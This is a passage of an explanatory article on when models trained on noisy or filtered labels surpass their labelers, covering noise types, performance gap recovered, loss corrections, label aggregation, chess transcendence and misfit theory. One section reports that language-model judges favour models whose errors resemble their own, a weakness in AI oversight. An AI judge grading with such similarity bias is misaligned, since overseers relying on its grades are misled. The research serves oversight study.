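# When a model trained on filtered noisy labels surpasses the labeler

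## What does it mean to surpass the labeler?

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from examples that come with answers, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses, product reviews marked positive or negative, or pairs of chatbot replies with a note of which one is better. These answers, or labels, come from paid workers, experts, hand-written rules or other models, and some are wrong. A model can still be more reliable than the source of its labels. For example, a labeler might be right on 75% of items. If a model trained only on those labels is right on 85% of new items of the same kind, it has surpassed its labeler by ten percentage points.

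The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%. Experts also make mistakes. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) studied photographs of the eye that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can lead to blindness. Different doctors agreed on only 55.4% of the grades, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

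The question also matters for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, and human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. Developers already use language models for some of the grading, and those models also make mistakes. If training could only copy the supervisor, models trained this way could never surpass their flawed supervisors.

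### Labelers, students and labels

The *labeler* is the person, rule or model whose labels are used in training. Many papers call it the "teacher" or "weak supervisor". A *judge* is a labeler that grades answers or picks the better of two. The *student* is the model that trains on the labels. The *true label* is the correct answer, which researchers withhold from training and use only to score the result. In practice, even the true label is partly a convention. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found photographs of a man holding a flatfish whose official label was "flatfish", but which the hired workers tended to label "man".

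The *noise rate* is the share of the labeler's labels that are wrong, so the labeler's accuracy is one minus the noise rate. For example, a labeler with a 25% noise rate is 75% accurate.

Two common repairs for noisy labels are *filtering*, which drops labels that look wrong or gives them less weight, and *relabeling*, which replaces them with a model's own predictions. Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a filter discards 150 of the wrong ones along with 50 correct ones. Of the 800 that remain, 700 are correct, so accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%. Song and colleagues call it over-cleaning when a filter discards too many correct labels. If a model instead relabels the 200 suspects and gets 160 right, all 1,000 examples stay in use and 860 have correct labels. The fair comparison for the student is still the labeler's 75%, rather than either of these higher figures, because the filter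 has probably removed many of the hard items, and fresh data will include such items.

### Random and systematic errors

A *random error* does not depend on the features of the example, so similar examples do not all go wrong in the same way. A clerk who knows the diagnosis but presses the wrong key makes a random error. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) lists such recording slips among the sources of bad labels. A *systematic error* is a mistake that the labeler repeats on a recognisable kind of example. A worker who reads every sarcastic review as praise makes a systematic error, and more labels from that worker would repeat it.

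Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits after changing each label, with probability one half, to a different digit. The network misread 2.29% of the test images, compared with 1.01% when all the labels were correct. When they corrupted 80% of the labels, it misread 8.23%, so the student was right on more than nine digits in ten even though the labeler was right on only one in five. Guan and colleagues say this result requires the labeler's errors to be random.

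Judges can fail to meet that condition. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), nine language models marked other models' written answers as correct or wrong without access to the solutions. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this tendency remained after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

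Statisticians also distinguish types of label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. They describe a labeler with a transition matrix, a table whose entry *T(i, j)* is the probability that an item of true class *i* receives label *j*. Noise is *class-conditional* if the same matrix applies to every example, so that the label probabilities depend only on the true class. In the simplest case, errors are spread evenly, so with *K* classes and a noise rate of ε, each wrong class has probability ε/(*K* − 1). With ten classes and 45% noise, the right class gets 55% of the labels and each wrong class gets 5%. More often, some errors are more likely than others. Song and colleagues give the example of a labeler who is more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a fish.

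Noise is *instance-dependent* if the table changes from one example to the next. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get the wrong label than a clear one. Human labeling noise was instance-dependent in the one careful test described here. Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer and frog, whose true labels were already available. They then split the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the workers' mistakes across clusters. Class-conditional noise would have produced nearly the same pattern of mistakes in each cluster of a class, but the patterns differed by more than chance could credibly explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). Burns and colleagues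 describe the labels of their small language models as instance-dependent too.

The two distinctions do not fully match. Class-conditional noise can still mislead a model. If a labeler called 60% of all trucks automobiles, "automobile" would be the most common label for a truck, and more data would not correct the error. Instance-dependent noise can also be fairly harmless. A radiologist who errs on 10% of clear films and 30% of blurry ones is still right on most of the blurry ones. For tasks with two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* sets a minimum condition that, for every input, the chances of mislabeling a positive and of mislabeling a negative must add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the label carries no information about the true class, and if they add up to more than 1, the label is evidence against the class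 it names.

### Four things to beat

A claim that a student "surpasses" needs an object, and papers use at least four.

The most direct benchmark is the labeler's accuracy on fresh items, meaning items outside the training set. The items must be fresh because a large neural network can memorise its training set, whatever the share of wrong labels. It would then repeat the labeler's answers on those items, errors included, and match the labeler's accuracy.

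When there are several labelers, the student can be compared with the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines surpassing the labelers this way, requiring the student's average reward on the test items to be higher than the best labeler's. The labelers were chess players. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 when it played its most probable moves, and so did a model with a limit of 1300. A third model, with a limit of 1500, did not surpass its players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a student can surpass its sources. Roughly, it can average away their mistakes (skill denoising), follow whichever source is good at the current case (skill selection), or apply skills to cases that no source handles (skill generalization).

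Even the best individual labeler may be the wrong baseline, since labelers can vote. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, individual workers' labels were right about 82% of the time, and the majority vote of three workers was right 91% of the time. A student with 85% accuracy beats the typical worker but not the vote. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that, for a class of simple students, none of three results implies another: beating the combined labels the student was trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on true labels.

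The third is the *untrained baseline*, the student's performance on the task before training on any of the labeler's labels. A digit recogniser that starts from random weights performs at about chance level, while a large language model may already do the task well when given a short instruction.

The last is the *ceiling*, the performance of the same student after training on true labels. It is usually hard to match, but a student trained on other labels can exceed it. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every value it learns. If the true value is 1, training on the truth yields ½. If the labeler overstates the value as 2, training on that label yields exactly 1, so the student does better with the wrong label than with the right one.

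These standards can lead to very different conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose two labelers are right on 66% and 78% of items, and each supplies half of the training labels. Student A's accuracy falls from 82% to 80% during training, while Student B's rises from 55% to 76%.

| What the student has to beat | Accuracy | Student A, at 80% | Student B, at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed labels | 72% | beats it by 8 | beats it by 4 |
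| The better labeler | 78% | beats it by 2 | misses it by 2 |
| Untrained baseline | 82% for A, 55% for B | misses it by 2 | beats it by 21 |
| Ceiling | 88% | misses it by 8 | misses it by 12 |

Student A outperforms both labelers, yet training made it worse. Student B learned a great deal and still falls short of the better labeler.

Anyone with a few trusted labels, meaning labels checked well enough to count as true, can make a fifth comparison. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides the excess error of a student trained only on those few labels by the excess error of the student trained on the labeler's labels. If the ratio is below 1, training directly on the trusted labels would have given a better model with less computation.

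### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed three of these quantities into one score, the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

A student that does no better than its labeler has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. With a labeler at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The student has closed three quarters of the gap between the labeler's performance and what the student could have achieved with true labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that imitated its labeler perfectly, including its flaws, would score 0.

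The PGR formula does not include the student's score before training, so a high PGR does not show that the labels taught the student much. If the student in the example scored 40% before training, the labels raised its score by 35 points. If it already scored 74%, they raised it by one point, whereas true labels would have raised it by six. The PGR is 0.75 in both cases, but in the second the student would have had a PGR of 0.70 before any training.

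Baseline measurements can show whether a student surpassed its labeler only because of prior ability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports averages over 180 training runs on language tasks, in which small models labeled data for larger ones. The untrained students were right on 75.1% of items, the labelers on 79.2%, the trained students on 82.5%, and students trained on true labels on 86.3%. The PGR computed from these averages is 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46. Training on the weak labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, about two thirds of the 11.2-point gain from true labels. Prior ability alone does not explain why these students surpassed their labelers, since they were less accurate than the labelers before training.

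PGR becomes unreliable when the labeler is nearly as good as the ceiling. With a labeler at 79% and a ceiling of 80%, a chance change of half a point in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5. If the labeler is better than the ceiling, the denominator becomes negative and the PGR is meaningless; *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the metric invalid in that case. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its PGR results because the labeler, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them.

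### The comparison that noise research tends to omit

Research on noisy labels predates these experiments with language models and has mostly compared training methods with one another and with plain training. The results tables seldom include the labeler's own accuracy, although readers can calculate it from the noise rate. The study by Wei and colleagues reports both the noise rates and the students' test accuracy, which is enough to compare the students with their labelers. The table below includes results for plain training and for Divide-Mix, a method that separates out suspect labels and trains two networks together. All figures are percentages.

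| Source of the labels | Labels that are right | Plain training | Divide-Mix | Plain training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vote of three workers | 90.97 | 87.77 | 95.01 | 92.92 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 82.77 | 85.02 | 95.16 | 92.92 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three labels | 59.79 | 77.69 | 92.56 | 92.92 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 59.80 | 55.50 | 71.13 | 76.70 |

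The first column comes from the training images, so it only estimates how the workers would do on the test images. The "worst" labels are somewhat artificial because Wei and colleagues used the true labels to pick a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers had given one, and no real worker was that bad. With those reservations, plain training surpasses the labeler in the two middle rows and falls short in the other two. It had little room to surpass the workers' vote, because even true labels would have put it only two points higher. Divide-Mix surpasses the labeler in every row. A ceiling applies only to the student and training method that produced it, and the last column is the ceiling for plain training, so Divide-Mix's scores of about 95% can exceed it. Divide-Mix itself reaches 95.37% on the true labels of CIFAR-10.

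On CIFAR-100, ten of the fourteen methods in the study's main comparison are less accurate than the workers who supplied the labels, whose accuracy was 59.80%. Eight of those ten improve on plain training, so they count as progress in a ranking of methods, but a user would still get more accurate answers from the workers.

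## How can training cancel a labeler's random errors?

Take a labeler who sorts items into two classes, positive and negative, and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the item. Some items are ambiguous, so that among cases with identical features only a share *p* are truly positive. A positive label can then come about in two ways. Either the item is positive and the labeler got it right, or it is negative and the labeler got it wrong. The chance *q* of a positive label is therefore

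q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If *e* is below one half, the factor (1 − 2*e*) is positive, so *q* exceeds one half exactly where *p* does. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts "positive" wherever *p* exceeds one half. The same rule therefore best predicts both the noisy labels and the true ones, and a student can find it without seeing any true labels.

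If a labeler flips a share *e* of binary labels at random, a classifier that is wrong on a share *r* of the items disagrees with a share *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r* of the labels. At *e* = 0.3, a classifier with 10% true error disagrees with 34% of the labels, and one with 20% true error disagrees with 38%. The more accurate classifier also has the lower error on noisy labels, so, as Cannings and colleagues point out, developers can tune a model on held-out noisy data without changing the procedure.

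### What the noise costs in data

Noise makes the correct answer harder to detect. At an error rate of *e* = 0.3, the factor (1 − 2*e*) is 0.4, so an item with a 90% true chance of being positive gets a positive label only 66% of the time, and its margin over one half shrinks from 40 points to 16. The chance fluctuation in an average of *n* labels is proportional to 1/√*n*, so a margin 0.4 times as wide needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels to be equally detectable.

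Cannings and colleagues derive the same factor, 1/(1 − 2*e*)², for the *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by a majority vote among the *k* most similar training items. As the data grow, noise multiplies the part of the excess error due to chance variation in the labels by this factor, but does not change the part due to differences between neighbours.

If 25 similar items share one true class and a labeler flips each label independently with 30% probability, the majority label is right about 98% of the time.

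| Flip rate | Signal left (1 − 2*e*) | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Majority of 25 labels is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 99.96% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times | 98% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 85% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 69% |

Guan and colleagues measure a noisy label's value differently, by its mutual information with the truth, which is how much the label reduces uncertainty about the true class. On a ten-class task, a perfect label carries 2.3 nats (a unit of information), while a label from a labeler who is right only 20% of the time and spreads the errors evenly carries 0.044 nats. By that measure, their 60,000 noisy digit labels should have been worth 1,148 clean ones, and in practice about 1,000 clean labels gave a similar result. With two equally common classes and a 30% flip rate, one clean label is worth about 8.4 noisy ones by the same measure,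 which is in the same range as 6.25.

### Unequal flip rates

Labelers often miss one class more than the other. Let *a* be the share of positives that the labeler flips and *b* the share of negatives. Then

q = (1 − a − b)p + b

and *q* crosses one half where *p* = (½ − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Suppose a screening service misses 40% of positives and raises a false alarm on 10% of negatives. The crossing point is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so a student that learns these labels perfectly calls an item positive only if its true chance is above 80%. An item with a 70% chance gets a positive label 45% of the time, and the student calls it negative. More data of the same kind would only fix the boundary more firmly in the wrong place.

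Someone who knows *a* and *b* can repair this. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L₊ be the penalty that a prediction would earn if the item were positive, and L₋ the penalty if it were negative. They replace the ordinary penalty with

- for a positive label: [(1 − b)L₊ − aL₋] / (1 − a − b)
- for a negative label: [(1 − a)L₋ − bL₊] / (1 − a − b)

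For the screening service, these penalties are 1.8L₊ − 0.8L₋ and 1.2L₋ − 0.2L₊. A true positive gets the first penalty 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, which averages to exactly L₊. The average for a true negative is exactly L₋. Averaged over many examples, the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on true ones. However, the corrected loss varies more from one example to the next, especially as *a* + *b* approaches 1 and the divisor shrinks.

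Their other, simpler repair keeps the ordinary loss but weights it by label. With the same flip rates, a mistake on an item labeled positive should count 0.65 and a mistake on one labeled negative 0.35, because this service's positive labels are more trustworthy than its negative ones. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, both methods reached over 88% accuracy. Natarajan and colleagues prove their guarantees for known flip rates, but in the experiments they chose the rates by cross-validation, trying values and testing them on held-out data.

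With more than two classes, the transition matrix replaces *a* and *b*. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) generalises the corrected loss by multiplying the vector of penalties, one for each possible label, by the inverse of the matrix. This "backward" correction works only if the matrix has an inverse. "Forward" correction avoids inverting the matrix. The student predicts the true class, the matrix converts that prediction into expected noisy labels, and the loss compares these with the noisy labels in the training data.

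Researchers long blamed disappointing results from such corrections on poor estimates of the matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested that explanation by supplying the exact matrix. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the forward-corrected networks peaked early, then fell with longer training to that of uncorrected networks. The guarantee holds for unlimited data, but a large network can memorise a finite set of labels. In their analysis, each image has one label, and a network that fits its training data completely minimises the corrected loss by picking the true class most likely to have produced that label. When errors fall evenly on all classes, that class is the same as the label, so the correction changes nothing. Correction therefore helps only while the network is still generalising across images, before it fits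 them one by one.

### When the right answer stays the most common

Uncorrected training also works with *K* classes if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The correct label is then still more common than any wrong one as long as the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy below this threshold, given enough data, without correction or filtering.

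When error rates differ between classes, it is enough for the right label to be the most common one if items are clear-cut, but not if they are ambiguous. The screening service labels 60% of positives and 90% of negatives correctly, so the right label is the most common one in both classes. Yet the item with a 70% true chance of being positive is labeled negative more often than positive.

Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition for two classes, and they let both flip rates vary from item to item. At every item that is not a pure toss-up, *a* + *b* must be below 1 and

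(a − b) / [(2p − 1)(1 − a − b)] < 1

The numerator is the imbalance between the flip rates. The denominator is small when the item is ambiguous or the total noise is high, so in those cases the condition holds only if the imbalance is small. For the screening service, the left side is 1.5 at *p* = 0.7, where the condition fails, and 0.75 at *p* = 0.9, where it holds. If the two rates are equal at each item, the numerator is zero and the condition holds for any rate below one half, even if the rate is higher for some items, such as blurry X-rays.

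### Which classifiers find the right boundary

These conditions guarantee that the right boundary can be learned from noisy labels, but not that a given method will learn it. Statisticians call a method consistent if its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows. Cannings and colleagues prove that the *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier stays consistent under their conditions if *k* grows with the training set, but more slowly. Support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin on either side, also stay consistent when the features lie within a bounded range. If all items have the same flip rate, both methods stay consistent at any rate below one half.

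Linear discriminant analysis usually does not cancel a labeler's random errors. This older method fits a bell-shaped cloud of points to each class and draws a straight boundary between the clouds. In one simulation, 90% of the items belonged to class 0 and 10% to class 1, and the labels of both classes were flipped 30% of the time. Out of every 100 items, 34 then carry the label "class 1", and 27 of those are really class 0. The method fits its class 1 cloud to this mixture, which shifts the boundary without changing its direction. The error with unlimited data is about 8.6% by the formula of Cannings and colleagues, compared with 7.0% for the best possible rule. The shifted boundary misses about 85% of class 1, while the best rule misses 54%. The method recovers the right boundary if the classes are equally common, and otherwise only at one particular distance between the classes.

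Even this flawed student, at 91.4% accuracy, is much more accurate than the labeler, who is right 70% of the time. But a rule that always predicts "class 0" would also beat the labeler, with 90% accuracy. When one class is rare, a model can be much more accurate than the labeler even if it has learned little more than which class is common.

Boosting builds a classifier in rounds, each time giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, so mislabeled examples keep gaining weight. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of boosting methods is inherently ill-suited to random label noise.

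Some errors can help. When an item has a 55% chance of being positive, the true labels of similar items are split almost evenly between the two classes. A labeler who tends to choose the likelier class for such items makes mistakes, but these labels match the best prediction more often than the true labels do. In one such setting with five features, Cannings and colleagues calculate that the excess error of the *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier falls to 0.92 times its value with true labels, and their simulations agree well with the theory. With the same average flip rate near the boundary but no such tendency, the excess error rises to 1.22 times its value with true labels.

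### Neural networks under heavy noise

Training a neural network has an effect similar to a vote among neighbours, because all examples adjust the same parameters. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested the limits of this effect in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by keeping a fixed set of correctly labeled images and adding more and more examples with random labels.

In one set of experiments, researchers added up to 100 random labels for every correct one in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Some random labels are correct by chance, so with 100 random labels per correct one, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, still classified 91% of the test digits correctly, while a perceptron, the simplest network in the comparison, classified 40% correctly. On CIFAR-10,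 with ten random labels per correct one, about 18% of the labels were correct and the best network reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, a network trained with five random labels per correct one placed the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the images.

In one respect, this design is easier to learn from than an ordinary noisy dataset. It adds noisy labels without removing any correct ones, whereas noise usually replaces correct labels. Most of the noisy examples also repeated images that appeared once with the correct label. To test whether this repetition mattered, Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 correctly labeled digits plus noisy examples drawn from either the same images or new ones. The results were essentially identical.

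To reach 90% on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of examples rose from 22,000 to 510,000, about 23 times as many. The square law from the two-class case predicts a similar ratio of (51/11)², or 21.5, because the lead of the right class over each wrong one fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

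They also tested noise that favoured particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Whether networks easily confuse the favoured class with the right one made little difference.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the tolerance to the way training combines corrections from many labels. A network learns from a batch of examples at a time, and each label pushes its parameters in some direction. Random labels push in many directions and roughly cancel, while the correct labels, which are slightly more frequent, push the same way. If this is right, larger batches should help. A small network trained on the digits did become more robust to noise as the batch size rose from 32 to 256, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy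 did not fall at all as the noise rose. They add that the same number of clean labels always gave better results, and that researchers still need a test set checked by experts.

### Several labelers

When several labelers label the same item, their errors can also cancel out. A majority vote does this crudely, because it counts a careless labeler's answer as much as a careful one's. Suppose two labelers who are each right 60% of the time call an item negative, and a third who is right 90% of the time calls it positive. The majority vote is negative, but if the labelers err independently and the classes are equally common, the item is four times as likely to be positive as negative.

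Nobody knows these accuracies without true labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate both. Their model gives each labeler a confusion matrix, which is a transition matrix for that labeler alone. The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each labeler's matrix from how often they depart from it. It then recomputes the probable true labels, giving more weight to labelers who agreed more often with the previous estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

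The original model uses only the labels, not the items themselves. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) train the confusion matrices together with an image classifier. Many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the same labels equally well, so they add a term that favours matrices in which the labelers are as unreliable as the data allow. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the classifier fits the labelers' answers exactly and, averaged over all labelers, right answers outnumber each kind of confusion. The method can work with a single label per image, because the classifier links similar images that different people labeled. The model assumes that labelers err independently of one another and of the image. If several of them learned from the same faulty guideline, their agreement would lead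 the model to overestimate their accuracy.

Guan and colleagues modeled individual labelers separately in a different way, using the retinal photographs described earlier. Their training set had 126,522 images, and most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of them. One network learned to predict the average of each image's grades. Another had 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the other doctors combined. For a new image, it averaged the 31 predictions. A third version learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 other images and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus.

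| What the network learned from | Wrong grades on the test |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Grades combined by estimated reliability | 23.74% |
| Each doctor separately, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Each doctor separately, learned weights | 20.58% |

Combining the grades before training, using a later method related to Dawid–Skene, gave almost no improvement. Most of the improvement came from training the network to predict each doctor's grade, which gives it more to learn from every image. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help further. These figures compare ways of training. They do not show that the network beat the best doctor, because the agreement rates quoted earlier measure how often doctors match each other, not how often they are right.

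### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang and colleagues used about a billion chess games from the website Lichess to train models of 50 million parameters. The models learned to continue the written record of a game, so each move served as a label. The researchers gave the models neither the rules nor a picture of the board. To rate a model, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

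Whether the model surpassed its players depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot surpass the best player this way, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. Near temperature 0, it always plays the most probable move, which is in effect a majority vote. If every player finds the right move 60% of the time and their mistakes differ, the imitator is right 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near 0. A classifier that reports its most probable class takes the same kind of vote by default.

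In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points. The gain came mostly from a few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

The proofs cover a single expert who sometimes moves at random, and several experts who each play perfectly in their own set of positions and at random elsewhere. The proofs assume unlimited data and players who all face the same positions. In real games, however, nearly every position after about move 15 is new, so the model has to infer the vote from similar positions.

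Zhang and colleagues also require variety among the players, and they suggest that too little of it explains why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In their view, a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player with random lapses, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one with lapses. Consistent with this, the stronger group's moves in common positions were less varied. Three datasets are weak evidence, though, and since the two successful models both ended up near 1500, a limit in the models themselves could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence of new ideas that a human expert could not have had.

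In their 2025 follow-up, Abreu and colleagues controlled the variety directly. They invented a world of people and places, simulated experts who each knew only part of it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1. Because the experts' mistakes were independent, their wrong answers were spread over many names while their right answers matched, so 20% was enough.

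Real people often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. Abreu and colleagues find that a model can still surpass its sources if people write more about what they know than what they don't. In their simulations, each expert knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, but wrote mainly about those, so few of the experts' mistakes entered the training data. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect.

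### Mistakes that do not cancel

Training doesn't cancel errors that come from a single labeler's fixed blind spot. Compare two people who label product reviews as positive or negative, each wrong on 30% of them. The first errs at random, so a majority vote among the labels of 25 similar reviews is right 98% of the time. The second mislabels every sarcastic review, which make up 30% of the total, and labels the rest correctly. The 25 nearest neighbours of a sarcastic review are also sarcastic, so all of them have the wrong label. A student model that learns these labels perfectly is right on 70% of new reviews, the same as the labeler, and using 2,500 neighbours instead of 25 would not improve its accuracy.

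## When can a student escape systematic errors?

A labeler with fixed habits, like the worker who misreads sarcasm, always gives the same answer to the same item. A student with unlimited data and enough flexibility to represent the labeler's rule fits the labels best by copying those answers, including the mistakes.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when the labeler is a model or a hand-written rule, whether an item's label is right or wrong normally involves no chance. They therefore argue that the usual theories of label noise do not fit. A student can copy the labeler's errors even from a limited sample. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions on its features and training, a student can fit any labels on the training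 sample almost exactly.

Yet students of fixed labelers often surpass them, as in the 180 language-model runs described earlier. Something must have kept those students from fully copying their labelers, and theorists have proposed several explanations.

### Errors outside the student's reach

The simplest reason a student might not copy the labeler's mistakes is that it cannot represent them. Suppose the task is to predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water, and we measure error by the *risk*, the average squared difference from the truth. Suppose also that the truth is a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines. The labeler's answers have the wrong slope, and they also wiggle. The student's best fit to these answers copies the wrong slope but leaves out the wiggle.

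Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They treat each model as a point in a space where the squared distance between two models is the average squared difference between their answers. Everything the student could become forms a region of that space, and training picks the point of the region nearest to the labeler. The *misfit* is the squared distance that remains between the two. If the region contains the truth, and if it is convex, meaning that any blend of two models in the region also belongs to it, then

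student's risk ≤ labeler's risk − misfit

To see why, we can move the student a little way towards the truth. Convexity keeps it inside the region, where no point is nearer to the labeler than the student's starting point. The directions from the student to the truth and to the labeler must therefore be at least 90 degrees apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labeler to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. For a linear model whose coefficients can take any value, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the squared distance equals the sum.

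In the straight-line example, suppose the wrong slope contributes a typical error of 3 and the wiggle contributes a typical error of 4. The labeler's risk is 3² + 4² = 25, the misfit is 16, and the student's risk is 9. More labels would not reduce the student's risk, because a straight line can reproduce the wrong slope.

The result changes if the student cannot fully represent the true relation. Suppose the true relation has a bend that no straight line can fit, while the labeler's errors stay the same. The student can now fit neither the bend nor the wiggle, so its risk is 9 plus the squared size of the bend.

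| Squared size of the bend | Labeler's risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 13 |
| 20 | 25 | 29 |

When the truth lies outside the student's range, the student replaces the labeler's error, here 16, with the error from its own inability to fit the truth. It gains only if that error is below 16. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers this case. It adds an error term that grows with the square root of the lowest risk the student could reach, plus terms that shrink as the number of labels grows.

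In synthetic tests of the theory, the labeler used features from a two-layer network and the student used features from an eight-layer network. The student's gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, which is its disagreement with the labeler. When the two networks were swapped, the misfit matched the student's loss instead. The same happened without a swap when the networks had learned their features from only 5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 each, because the smaller network then had the better features. Disagreement with the labeler is therefore a sign of improvement only if there is some other reason to think the student can represent the truth better.

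In an experiment on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, a separate student was trained on the labels from each of eight labelers. Subtracting the misfit from the labeler's risk correctly identified the best student. However, every student's risk was higher than this difference, by 0.04 to 0.17 on risks of about 1.1 to 1.2, so the gains were smaller than the misfit. The method also requires the labeler's true risk, which can't be measured from unlabeled data alone. Anyone with enough trusted labels to measure it could test the students directly.

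Language models usually train on a different penalty, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the labeled answer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to cross-entropy for convex regions. For non-convex regions, the paper gives a similar inequality for blends of *k* student models, with an error term that vanishes as *k* grows.

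Geometry helps little with the sarcastic reviews. The worker takes every review literally, which is a simpler rule than the correct one, so a student that can recognise sarcasm can almost certainly represent the literal reading too.

### Neighbours with the right label

A student may not copy the labeler's mistakes, even if it could represent them, when copying them would force it to treat similar items differently. For example, a labeler is given ten film reviews, all negative, some of which paraphrase each other. It labels six correctly and two wrongly, and skips the other two. Each wrongly labeled review paraphrases three correctly labeled ones, each skipped review paraphrases two, and chains of paraphrases connect all ten.

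A student that gives paraphrases the same answer must call all ten reviews negative or all ten positive. Six of the eight labels are negative, so the student that best fits the labels calls all ten negative. This corrects the two wrong labels, which Lang and colleagues call *pseudolabel correction* (a pseudolabel is a label that comes from a model or a rule). The student also classifies the two reviews that the labeler skipped correctly, which they call *coverage expansion*.

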